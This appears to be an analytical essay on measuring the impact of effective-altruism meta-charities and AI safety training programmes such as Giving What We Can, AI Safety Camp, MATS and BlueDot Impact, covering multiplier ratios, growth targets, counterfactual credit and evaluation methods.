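Todd suspected that the limit affected hiring too. In the comments on his *Why we need more meta* (2015), he guessed that many meta-charities employed too few people because their donors liked to see a large ratio. He was replying to a commenter with the opposite worry, who wanted organisations to say in advance when they would stop creating jobs for people they knew. The Centre for Effective Altruism was advertising 13 jobs, and GiveWell had grown from 18 full-time staff to 30 in about six months. Todd answered that GiveWell aimed to keep its budget at 10% of the money it moved.

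That target is a ratio of 10 to 1, the kind of limit he criticised two months later. The commenter's worry is a good reason to have such a limit. A charity that must move $8 for every dollar it spends can't keep hiring just because someone will pay the salaries.

A falling ratio doesn't always deter donors, either. Giving What We Can's multiplier fell from 30 to 6, partly because staff chose to invest in growth. The organisation published the lower figure in 2025 and expanded its core team from 10 people to 16 the same year, according to *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026). In September 2026, Whitfield commented on the latest evaluation that Giving What We Can no longer necessarily aimed for 30, because a figure that high probably meant it was passing up good opportunities. It now aims for at least 5, both on average and for each new growth activity.

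A minimum multiplier of 5 would let the charity in the example spend $640,000, enough for the company talks. A minimum of 6 would allow only $533,000. Grilo asked why the minimum for new activities should be so far above 1, since anything above 1 raises more than it costs. Whitfield answered in part that the evaluation counts donations to all effective charities equally. A donor who cares about only some of their causes gets a lower multiplier than the published one, so the organisation needs a margin.

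### Projects that can show results in time

Todd's worry that founders were choosing projects whose ratio they could prove quickly is hard to check, because nobody records the charities that people decide not to start. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for rejecting applicants to its 2025 open call are better evidence. When a proposal had an expected return of only about 1.5 to 2.5, the staff preferred projects whose potential they could learn about within one or two years, and usually passed on those that needed three years or more. They also often turned down expensive pilots, though they gave $20,000 to a new group testing effective giving in Turkey.

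One commenter thought a year or two was too short, because it can take several years to persuade a rich person to give money away, and many do so only late in life. Another couldn't see how most of the benefits would last once the grant ended and the staff stopped working. Basnak expected some benefits to last, especially where a grant had helped to start an organisation, but said this wasn't the case for many of the grants.

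Coefficient Giving had about $1.6 million to divide among 11 organisations, so it was reasonable to favour projects that would soon show whether they worked. But anyone who reads its reasons before applying next time will want to propose something cheap with results by the second year. The funder seems aware of this danger. Among the open questions in its 2026 plans is whether it is "being drawn too much toward what's easier to evaluate", because money arrives sooner than career changes.

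### Evaluation, interns and the founder's week

A charity that has to prove its ratio will want a rigorous evaluation as early as possible. Todd thought early evaluation took a significant part of leaders' time, on top of fundraising. If a founder spends half the week on fundraising, as some advisers recommend, and one day on evaluation, only a day and a half remains for the programme and the team. Todd suggested that young organisations might put off in-depth evaluation until they had more staff.

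But evaluation can also help a charity decide what to do. Giving What We Can decided to concentrate on the lifetime pledge partly because of its 2020–2022 evaluation. Its 2023–2024 evaluation found that only about 30% of pledgers were still recording donations after five years, and the charity concluded that it should work harder at keeping them. Without these results, it might have spent its growth budget on recruiting people who soon stopped giving.

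Giving What We Can was more than ten years old by then and had plenty of records to analyse. A charity in its first year has few, so a long report would be mostly guesswork, and Todd's advice makes more sense there. The danger is that founders also postpone quick checks, such as spending an afternoon phoning ten users to ask what they would have done without the charity.

Todd thought the marginal-impact test led charities to hire too fast at first and too slowly later. In the first couple of years, the founders should be trying different products, and most new staff aren't much help with that. Once something works, they should hire as fast as they can. A charity protecting its ratio will instead hire whenever the next person won't lower it, usually a few people every year. Todd thought the Centre for Effective Altruism had hired too many people early on for this reason, especially interns.

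Interns are cheap, so they hardly affect the ratio even if they achieve very little. The bigger drawback is that they take up the founders' attention, which doesn't appear in the accounts because the charity was paying the founders anyway. Todd also thought that an organisation hoping to be huge in ten years should hire slowly at the start to protect its culture. All this comes from his own experience, and he didn't compare charities that hired early with charities that waited.

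### Marketing that lean charities don't buy

Basnak's observation that lean charities underspend on marketing fits this pattern. Suppose a charity with two staff spends $150,000 and moves $900,000, a ratio of 6. It could hire a marketer for $75,000, with an even chance of moving another $900,000 or nothing. The expected ratio for the hire is also 6, but if the hire fails, the charity's overall ratio falls to 4 and the director has to explain the drop.

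A funder with twenty such charities could expect about ten of the hires to work, so it is much better placed to take the risk than any one director. This is a good argument for Coefficient Giving's planned top-up grants for experiments.

It is less obvious why a funder should pay a marketing firm to help charities for free, instead of giving them the money to hire one. Coefficient Giving's answer is that some organisations don't recognise the value of such help until they have tried it, and others are reluctant to risk scarce money on it. It hopes they will pay for the help themselves once they have seen the results. A funded firm can also help charities that the funder doesn't support directly. Good Impressions, the agency it pays, has worked with about 60 nonprofits, think tanks and foundations, and also gets money from another funder, Longview Philanthropy. One commenter agreed that charity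 leaders often don't know whether it is responsible to spend donors' money on outside services. (The commenter had founded an organisation that provides them.)

Free help makes the multiplier harder to interpret. If the two-person charity gets $75,000 of free marketing that brings in $300,000, it will report $1.2 million moved for $150,000, a ratio of 8. Including the cost of the marketing lowers the ratio to 5.3, below the 6 it had before. The marketing may still have been worth paying for, because it brought in $4 for every $1 spent, but a funder comparing published ratios has to add its cost back.

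### What a growth target does

In 2025 Giving What We Can set a goal of a million pledgers giving $3 billion a year. That April it announced in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) that it would stop or hand over 10 projects to concentrate on the pledge. One was a programme in which school students learn about three charities and vote on which should receive a donation. It expected about 15,000 votes in seven countries by the end of that school year. Another was a lottery whose winners decide where everyone's donations go. It had run 16 times and directed $4.7 million.

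The staff still believed in many of these projects and looked for other organisations to take them over. A team of ten probably couldn't do all of them well, so the cuts may have been overdue. But a growth target can narrow what an organisation does, just as a ratio can. The staff also stopped supporting local groups of pledgers, which they called valuable for existing members but not a major driver of growth. A year later, they had made helping pledgers keep their promise a priority. They published no evidence that the groups had helped with this, but a team counting new pledges has little reason to look for it.

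Counting sign-ups also hides the people who have stopped giving. Giving What We Can has donation data for only about 30% of its pledgers, and some weak evidence that many of the others aren't meeting their pledge. In 2025 Grilo complained that the website's description of its community would make readers think nearly everyone in it was donating. Whitfield replied that the site stated how many people had taken the pledge, and that the pledge doesn't require anyone to report donations. That is true, but a donor using the growth test should start from about 3,400 active pledgers, not 11,200. The long-term goal is better in this respect because it requires a million pledgers to give an average of $3,000 a year, and people who never give don't help meet that average.

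Growth may also change who signs up. In *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, Rohin Shah (2016) guessed that new pledgers were on average less committed than the previous year's because there were more of them. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* made a similar guess about MATS, where the first participants had often cared about AI safety for years. As the programme ran more and larger rounds, it had already taken many such people.

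Shah helped to coordinate local effective-altruism groups, and described how the people running them might start working to raise the numbers they track. A team that supports university groups might count how many are large. The groups could then hold big talks and count vaguely interested students as members. A group that counts pledges could attract students with free food and press them to sign. Shah didn't think these stories were literally true, but had seen weaker versions. Local groups sometimes prioritised the number of pledges over their quality, and many students said they would take the pledge and then didn't.

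Ratios encourage the same behaviour. In another of Shah's examples, a malaria charity keeps its cost per net low by working where nets are cheap to distribute instead of where malaria is worst. But growth figures are easier to inflate than ratios, because they usually leave out costs and what would have happened anyway.

### Tenfold growth at Probably Good

Probably Good is a small charity that gives career advice. It received a grant from Coefficient Giving in late 2024 to expand, and announced the results in May 2026 in *We grew ~10x last year*. The last column of the table below shows each figure divided by its growth.

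| | Latest figure | Growth | Implied starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People helped into impactful careers | 85+ | 17 times | 5 |
| Clicks on job adverts per year | 150,000+ | 38 times | about 3,900 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 13,000+ | 29 times | about 450 |
| LinkedIn followers | 9,000+ | 20 times | about 450 |

The multiples are large partly because the starting points were small. Eighty-five career changes could still do a lot of good if Probably Good caused them.

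Siobhan Ball, a reader, asked Probably Good how it separated the changes it had caused from those that would have happened anyway, particularly in a tough job market. Probably Good replied that it asked people how likely they would have been to change careers without its help, and looked at their comments and which services they had used. It called this "very much a work in progress".

That answer is honest, but it doesn't show how much the charity's impact grew. Suppose the charity caused four of the first five career changes, because it had spent hours with each person, but only 20 of the latest 85, because most of the others had clicked on a job advert they would have seen elsewhere. Its impact would then have grown fivefold rather than 17-fold. The announcement doesn't include costs, so a donor can't tell whether each dollar was doing more good than before or less.

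Probably Good was also doing some of what Todd recommends for a young organisation. It restarted its advice programme almost from scratch, and paused its workshops and recruitment service so that its advisers could concentrate on advising. But a charity that has just rebuilt its main service may not have product-market fit yet, and if it doesn't, its growth rate is of little use to a donor.

### Promises about 2040

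Todd accepted that growth judgements are easier to get wrong, but he thought avoiding such bets altogether would go too far, because nobody would ever properly test a new project.

An honest promise can also be hard to check. Giving What We Can says its planned growth of 40% puts it on course for a million pledgers by 2040. If new lifetime pledges rise by 40% a year from 1,080 in 2025, the total will be about 600,000 at the end of 2040 and will pass a million in 2042. If they rise by 30% a year, the total in 2040 will be about 250,000. But in 2026 the two growth rates differ by only about 100 pledges, and one good conference could make up much of that difference.

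Nearer-term targets are more useful to a donor. Giving What We Can, for example, hopes to have more than 20,000 pledgers recording at least $100 million a year in high-impact donations by the end of 2028.

### The meta trap

A recruiting organisation can grow quickly without leading to any more direct work. Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) called this kind of failure the "meta trap" in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* (2015).

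Hurford gave the example of a donor who pays someone to find volunteer mentors. The mentors advise new university groups, the groups recruit students, and the students graduate and give to charities recommended by GiveWell. Hurford had funded something like this. The plan is five steps away from helping anyone, and if each step has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan has a 33% chance. It could still be a good bet if success would move enough money, but Hurford thought each extra step called for more scrutiny.

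The chain might also never reach direct work. If the groups tell students that starting more groups is the most valuable thing they can do, the students will do that. As a student, Hurford had joked about founding Club Club, which would meet only to recruit more members. A donor who looked only at membership growth might think Club Club was doing very well. To guard against this, Hurford split each year's donations equally between meta-charities and direct work, and encouraged others to keep a substantial stake in direct work too.

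Todd replied a month later, because people had started citing the article as a reason not to fund meta-charities. He wrote that everyone agreed the movement shouldn't spend everything on recruiting, so the useful question was how much it was already spending. He estimated less than 5%, so an even split would have meant increasing meta-charities' funding tenfold. He thought the best share was 10–20%, which made him less keen on meta-charities than Hurford, but he still wanted them to grow.

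A commenter checked this with a spreadsheet of budgets and, after some corrections, got $3.2 million for meta-charities and $62 million for direct work, or about 5%. But in a 2014 survey of people who called themselves effective altruists, about 20% of donations, by number rather than value, went to meta-charities. Todd thought the survey over-represented people who liked meta-charities, which seems likely. The movement was therefore either well below his preferred range or already at the top of it, depending on whether its members included the many GiveWell donors who had never heard of the survey.

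His reply counts against the claim that meta-charities had too much money overall. It doesn't help a donor decide whether a particular five-step plan will work, because a field can be short of money and still contain a Club Club.

Shah was less worried about organisations recruiting for each other forever, because nearly every chain ends in some direct work. Shah thought the greater danger was that everyone along the chain might be too optimistic. If five organisations each overstate their effect on the next by 20%, the estimate of the final impact will be about 2.5 times the true figure. Open Philanthropy's minimum return of 2 to 1 is partly a response to this problem. Basnak explained that organisations further from direct work seemed more likely to overestimate their impact, and mentioned the meta trap. The minimum protects the funder only when the estimate is no more than twice the true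 figure, so it would not be enough in this example.

Todd asked Shah for a detailed case that these problems were real. Shah gave the example of an effort to start local groups by email. Its organisers estimated that each hour of staff time had generated between $187 and $1,270, but they left out the work of the volunteers who ran the groups. Including about 20 volunteer hours per group lowered the range to between $167 and $890, and Shah also suspected that more groups had gone quiet than the organisers assumed. Shah estimated about $200 an hour, which seemed only just worthwhile if Giving What We Can was also overvaluing its pledges. Giving What We Can valued a pledge at $73,000 then and values it at $15,000 now. If the organisers used the old value, applying the new one reduces Shah's estimate to about $40 an hour.

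Todd thought the volunteers might have given up little of value, since they would mostly have spent the time on other student activities, such as a chess society. Shah strongly disagreed, because running the group at Berkeley had taken about ten hours a week that would otherwise have gone to another class, a paid teaching job or research.

Five years later, Shah accepted that the article's main weakness was not showing the traps happening in practice, but thought the complaint about other people's time had become stronger. People trying to bring newcomers into AI safety often asked Shah for an hour or two, and Shah doubted that anyone was taking those hours into account.

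## Measuring what AI safety training programmes achieve

The results of AI safety training programmes are harder to measure than those of Giving What We Can, which can at least count the dollars its pledgers donate. The programmes change people's careers, and each change is worth only as much as the research that follows. That research takes years to appear and is hard to judge even then. People in the field sometimes disagree about whether a particular job does good or harm. AI Safety Camp, which has trained newcomers since 2018, lists a job at OpenAI among those its alumni have taken, although its organisers think such jobs do more harm than good.

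Several programmes also tend to train the same person. Adam Kaufman joined a student AI safety group at Harvard, met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a retreat, did a MATS fellowship at Redwood, and now works there. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Kaufman calls the student group fairly counterfactual and the conversation with Shlegeris probably counterfactual, and says the chance to intern at Redwood was necessary. If that is right, the student group, the retreat's organisers and MATS can each claim one new researcher, and a funder who adds up their reports will count Kaufman three times.

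### Eight people out of 101

In 2024 Arb Research tried to estimate the cost of producing a new AI safety researcher by assessing AI Safety Camp. The camp, now online, puts newcomers into teams that work on a research project for a few months, often alongside a job or degree. Sam Holton led the assessment, using two methods.

The first was a survey of all 249 attendees, of whom only 24, about 10%, replied. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Four out of 24 is 17%, but the people the camp had helped most also had the most reason to reply. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%, about a tenth as high.

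For the second method, Holton's team looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Twenty-one had published something on AI or AI safety since the camp and nothing before it, not counting their camp project and any work that followed from it. Holton removed those who were already researchers in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers had plausibly changed. Holton estimated with 70% confidence that future camps would convert 5–10% of participants.

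With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, given chance alone. There is no comparison group. People who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in AI safety, as Holton acknowledged, so some of the eight might have published anyway. The count could also be too low, because it misses anyone who went into policy work and published nothing.

To get a cost per researcher, Holton assumed 100 participants a year and used the two ends of the organisers' proposed budget:

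| Annual budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

Arb Research's central range was $12,000–$30,000 per researcher. This pairs the cheaper camp with the lower conversion rate and the more expensive camp with the higher one, which is reasonable if more funding raises the conversion rate. According to AI Safety Camp, the cheaper budget of $58,000 would pay two organisers to start the teams, without continuing support or stipends. The larger budget of $313,000 would add a third organiser, more support and $185,000 in stipends. The tenth camp spent $189,000, which on Holton's other assumptions comes to between $19,000 and $38,000 per researcher.

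The assumed camp size matters just as much. The three camps that Holton's team tracked had about 34 participants each in the sample, not the assumed 100. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, says in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that the camp received $120,000 in 2021. If a camp of 34 people spent all of that and converted 7.9% of them, each new researcher would have cost about $45,000. The central range therefore depends on the camp tripling in size without converting a smaller share of its participants.

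One reader of the assessment objected to treating all the camps as one programme, because their format, leadership and participants had differed so much. This objection applies to the survey, which pooled the camps, but applies less to the tracking, which covered only three consecutive online camps, partly for this reason. From about the eighth camp, however, project leaders were often not established researchers, and the 7.9% figure doesn't measure how well that works.

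The camp commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, two of whose directors had attended the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, stepped back so that Holton, who had no connection with the camp, could lead the work. The report still names Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp. But Holton did publish the 1.6% figure along with the flattering ones, which is more than most programmes have done.

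### Whether $30,000 is cheap

Holton compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals working on risks such as those from AI. The fund was paying about $53,000 a year to people learning AI safety skills and about $80,000 a year to researchers. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but it mostly takes people at an earlier stage, and someone still has to pay them once they become researchers.

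Suppose a fund can afford 20 researchers at $80,000 a year, and the camp produces a twenty-first candidate for $30,000. If the newcomer is only as good as the weakest of the 20, hiring them means dropping someone equally good, and the $30,000 achieves nothing. If the newcomer's work is worth 50% more than that researcher's, the fund gains the equivalent of $40,000 a year and recovers the cost in nine months. If a university or company pays the newcomer's salary instead, the fund gets a whole career of research for $30,000.

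A funder can learn little from the cost per researcher without knowing whether the field is short of people or money. Holton tentatively guessed that creating new researchers was slightly better than giving more money to established ones.

### How the camp nearly closed

While Holton was working on the assessment, the camp was running out of money. Some of its earlier grants had come from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and after FTX collapsed the organisers set aside $255,000 in case they had to return it. In 2023 they froze a year's salary for all three staff. One left, and Ellen and Linda Linsefors ran the ninth camp as volunteers.

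Early in 2024, AI Safety Camp warned that this camp might be its last. Five donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, a website for funding projects, but they would get their money back unless the total reached $28,000. In its appeal, the camp quoted the central range of $12,000–$30,000 per new researcher. By that estimate, the $28,000 that could have kept the camp running was about the cost of producing one or two researchers.

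Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder to ask. In the comments on its funding case, AI Safety Camp explained that it had mostly not applied, because the funder's programmes were for university courses or for selecting very talented people. A short application in early 2023 to replace the FTX money had failed. Ellen had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, and thought this hadn't helped. (This is only the organisers' side of the story.)

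Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a more informative reason. Habryka had reviewed the 2023 project leaders and their plans, and was excited by only a small fraction of them. The fund's grants to earlier camps still seemed good to Habryka, but the new project leaders seemed markedly worse, so the earlier results were a poor guide to the 2023 camp.

Habryka judged the product and the team, as Todd recommends, but reached the opposite conclusion from the one Todd usually had in mind. The camp had a decent ratio and a growing number of participants, but a funder rejected it because its future looked worse than its past. The assessment tracked people from earlier camps, so it couldn't settle the disagreement. Habryka's impression was not strong evidence either. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers,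 the two who had done best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

A commenter on the appeal made a fuller case against the camp, noting that all but two of the papers it listed dated from 2021 or earlier. The commenter argued that MATS had become more prestigious and was probably attracting the strongest applicants, and that if a few researchers do most of the good, the number of new researchers is the wrong measure. They also questioned Ellen's research judgement, because Ellen had shared arguments that advanced AI can never be controlled. An alumnus replied that Ellen had been posting such arguments during the camp they attended, which had been excellent anyway.

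Linsefors answered that most of the camp's value lay in what people published afterwards, which the list of papers left out. She also argued that MATS can't select perfectly, and that many people can't take months off for a full-time programme. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research after attending both, thought MATS had helped more but that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. An organiser estimated that the camp cost $600–$3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS spent about $50,000 per participant, which would make the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper.

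The appeal succeeded. Linsefors reported in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* that two staff had managed 159 participants and had raised just enough to pay themselves for one more camp, which ran in early 2025. For the next camp, Ellen sought up to $300,000 and raised $45,115, slightly more than the minimum for a camp with 25 projects.

Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 but hesitated to give more, partly because he was puzzled that other donors weren't excited. Another donor shared this worry and offered $500 on condition that others gave about 30 times as much. Donors who reason like this can mislead each other, since each treats the others' caution as evidence when it may only reflect the same uncertainty. Lucius Bushnaq, a camp alumnus at Apollo Research who has given $5,500, thought the usual funders had been wrong about the camp in the same way since the beginning.

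The AI Safety Camp programme for January to April 2026 went ahead, but Linsefors had left to return to research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had helped pay for earlier camps, then offered to match donations for the twelfth camp until the end of March, with up to $90,000 still available. AI Safety Camp also planned to examine the assumptions behind proposed projects more rigorously, which might address part of Habryka's complaint.

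### Quality-adjusted research years

The commenter who disliked counting researchers wanted to count the value of their research instead. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, published a model for doing this in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs).

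Other people's years count for more or less than one. The model multiplies several factors together for each year of a person's career and adds up the results:

research time × role × ability × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI

A programme's benefit is the total number of QARYs with the programme minus the total without it. In the center's simplest example, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Without the programme, they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. Over a 58-year career, each student's expected contribution is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The programme therefore produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

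That example leaves out the time discount, which is usually 20% a year. If you add it and change nothing else, the programme produces about 3 QARYs per $1 million instead of 58, because most of those 58 years are far in the future.

The center uses such a steep discount because new research topics often grow exponentially. One of the first three people in a field can do more to shape it than one of 300, and if work on a topic had started a year earlier, the field might now be 20% larger. Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI systems to study, so later work could be worth more. With the 20% discount, a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 years of research done then.

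The center applied the model to several real programmes:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| The center's own summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| A student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| A workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
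| A social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Atlas does badly mainly because its students are so young. Before the adjustments for productivity, leaving the field and time, it scored 340 per $1 million. The social event does about 6,000 times as well as Atlas, a gap so large that a funder should question the model before paying for more such events. The people who attend are already researchers, so the benefit begins at once if a few of them change topic, but the number who would is a guess. The center described its figures as a starting point for discussion, and many of the inputs were quick guesses.

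The model also counts only research, so it excludes work by politicians or lobbyists. The camp's projects on slowing down AI development would count only if they produced research.

In the discussion of Holton's assessment, a commenter used the unit to estimate the camp's value. They assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of research, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. After someone pointed out that this was far too optimistic by the center's method, the commenter applied a 20% annual discount, which reduces ten years to about 4.5. They also assumed that only half the recruits would become research scientists, and ignored the engineers. The estimate fell to 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 75 QARYs per $1 million. If recruits take three years to start, it halves again.

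An estimate of 75 places the camp above the center's summer course and below its student group, but this ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. The same calculation gives anything from about 37 to 370 over the full range of $6,000–$60,000 per researcher. If research gains 20% in value each year instead of losing it, the 75 becomes about 430. The commenter also assumed that the recruits would have average ability and work on an average topic, whereas the center rated some topics ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The model can help two people find the assumption they disagree about, but a funder can't use it to determine whether the camp is a better buy than a student group.

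### Who gets the credit

Another approach is to ask people who already work in the field how they got there. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on reducing global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Coefficient Giving asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that it was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%), effective-altruism conferences (12%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about AI and rationality (11%).

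These results are strong evidence that field-building affects careers, but they probably exaggerate the effect. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through organisations that do field-building, and people answering a funder's survey may think first of what that funder supports. The grantmaker who reported the results pointed out both problems and said the team tries to correct for them when it uses the data. The survey also mostly captures influences from 2020 to 2022. Only 2% named MATS, for example, but MATS was very new then.

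A bigger problem for the marginal-impact test is that the survey covers only people who got into the field or seemed likely to. Eighty-two of them named a university group, but judging the groups' marginal impact also requires knowing what they cost and how many of their members went on to do something else. A group may also have been an important influence without being a necessary one, since someone who credits it might have found the same ideas on a website a few months later.

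Apollo Research shows how hard it can be to divide credit for a new organisation. Hobbhahn says it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", but also credits a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, encouragement from other researchers, and Apollo's first donors. AI Safety Camp counts both of Apollo's founders among its alumni. Hobbhahn said the camp influenced the decision to go deeper into AI safety, but didn't mention it when listing what had mattered most.

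Bushnaq, however, doubts that any other programme at the time could have replaced the camp, and says that Apollo's research on the inner workings of AI models has some connection to ideas from the camp. The camp may therefore deserve more credit for part of Apollo's research than for Apollo's existence.

Overlap like this is fairly common. One review of the profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety fellowships found that 139 (21%) had done at least one other fellowship. Nine had done both AI Safety Camp and MATS. Shapley values could divide the credit between programmes, but they have the same weakness here as with donations. A funder deciding whether to close the camp needs to know whether its alumni would have found another way into the field. Coefficient Giving funds many of these programmes, so it can skip dividing the credit and ask how many fewer good researchers there would be if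 a particular programme closed.

Without a programme, the same people might still have entered the field, but later. Bushnaq thinks that getting a job in AI safety without the camp would probably have taken at least another year, and might never have happened. Suppose someone does ten years of research, starting now, and would otherwise have started a year later and stopped at the same time. If each year of research is worth 20% less than the one before, the extra year is worth 1 QARY. If the person would otherwise never have entered the field, the gain is all ten years, worth about 4.5 QARYs. A programme that speeds someone up by a year should therefore claim credit for about 22% of a researcher. In MATS's 2024 alumni analysis, 10% of respondents said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

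### What happens to the people who are turned down

More recent evaluations still rely mostly on asking alumni. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the results are closer to an upper bound on its impact. When it asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

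Better skills can add to the field's research, but a stronger CV may only help one applicant beat another. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good, the programme has mostly just changed who got the job. It may still have saved the employer some effort, since choosing from hundreds of applicants takes a lot of work and a competitive fellowship has already screened its participants. Evaluators could estimate how much the programme changed by asking employers who their second choice was and how much worse that person would have been.

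In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

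The head of MATS thought this was a selection effect. The camp had paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and better-funded programmes had less reason to. Coefficient Giving had also investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. That may be enough for Coefficient Giving, but other donors and people choosing between programmes can't check the work.

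The specialist proposed comparing the last applicants a programme accepted with the first ones it rejected. Early ratings of researchers are so unreliable that the two groups should be nearly equal in ability, and any later difference would mostly be due to the programme. Much of the data already exists, because programmes keep application scores, and people's jobs are usually public.

Suppose 75% of the last 30 people accepted are working in AI safety eighteen months later, compared with 50% of the first 30 rejected. The programme would have raised participants' chance of working in the field by 25 percentage points, not 75. But with groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 point to 49. Most programmes would need to pool their data to get a more precise estimate, and readers could then learn little about any one programme from the result.

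Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, raised a different problem with comparing applicants near the cutoff. They expected the best three participants in a course of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and nobody near the cutoff is comparable to those three. The specialist replied that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. Either way, the comparison is more useful for deciding whether to admit ten more people than whether to run the programme at all.

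Choosing at random among good applicants would give better evidence about the whole group. The head of MATS objected that its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that giving them weaker ones would waste scarce time. The head also argued that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, while AI may match human abilities within a few years. These are reasonable objections to random selection, but they don't apply to checking what happened to people MATS has already rejected.

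The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next round.

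## Funding AI safety field-building for growth

Funders have supported programmes without waiting for them to follow up the applicants they rejected. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Three of the organisations it supports, MATS, BlueDot Impact and Kairos, have all grown very quickly. Each has also published some evidence of what its participants did next, but this is much more limited than the evidence of growth.

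### MATS, from five fellows to 446

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project run by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes this as its first grant to what became MATS. MATS's first cohort, in winter 2021–22, had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort. MATS now has a few dozen full-time staff, and in autumn 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three.

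The donations listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* add up to about $6.2 million in 2024 and $20.9 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave 96% of the 2025 total.

These figures show that MATS can attract applicants, mentors and funders. The main evidence of its impact is what alumni do afterwards. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on AI alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it, and the other 29% were doing independent research. According to Kidd, who has co-led MATS since 2022, 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety by late 2025, and 10% had founded an organisation or team.

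In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes, treats this as a sign that many of them would have entered the field anyway. That may be right, but someone willing to work unpaid for a summer may still need a mentor, and most respondents thought mentorship provided a significant part of the programme's value.

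Kidd has also published an estimate of what one more fellow costs, $40,800, which few of these organisations provide. If the fellowship raises a person's chance of working in AI safety by 25 percentage points, as in the invented comparison with rejected applicants, each additional person in the field costs about $163,000. If it raises the chance by 75 points, the cost is about $54,000. In 2026, after its donations had more than tripled, MATS advertised for an impact analyst, who could reduce this sort of uncertainty.

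### BlueDot Impact's 10,000 trainees

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives these figures:

| Year | People trained | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | |
| 2023 | 900 | |
| 2024 | 3,500 | $5 million |
| 2025 | | $25 million |
| 2026 | over 10,000 in total | $71 million in total |

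BlueDot has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year. It also makes grants to people who want to change careers or start projects, and has awarded $12.6 million so far, so not all the money it raises pays for teaching. Its early trainee counts are somewhat imprecise, though growth is very large on either count. The table implies 1,300 trainees in 2022 and 2023, but an earlier BlueDot article counted more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses by about the start of 2024.

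BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters complains that it doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it asked, or explain its method. A quick calculation shows why this matters. A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, and BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated in October 2026 that two or three thousand people in the whole world work full-time on making AI go well. Unless BlueDot trained nearly everyone in the field, either the 25% applies to only some of its graduates or "impactful roles" includes a lot of jobs outside AI safety. (Some will be in biosecurity.)

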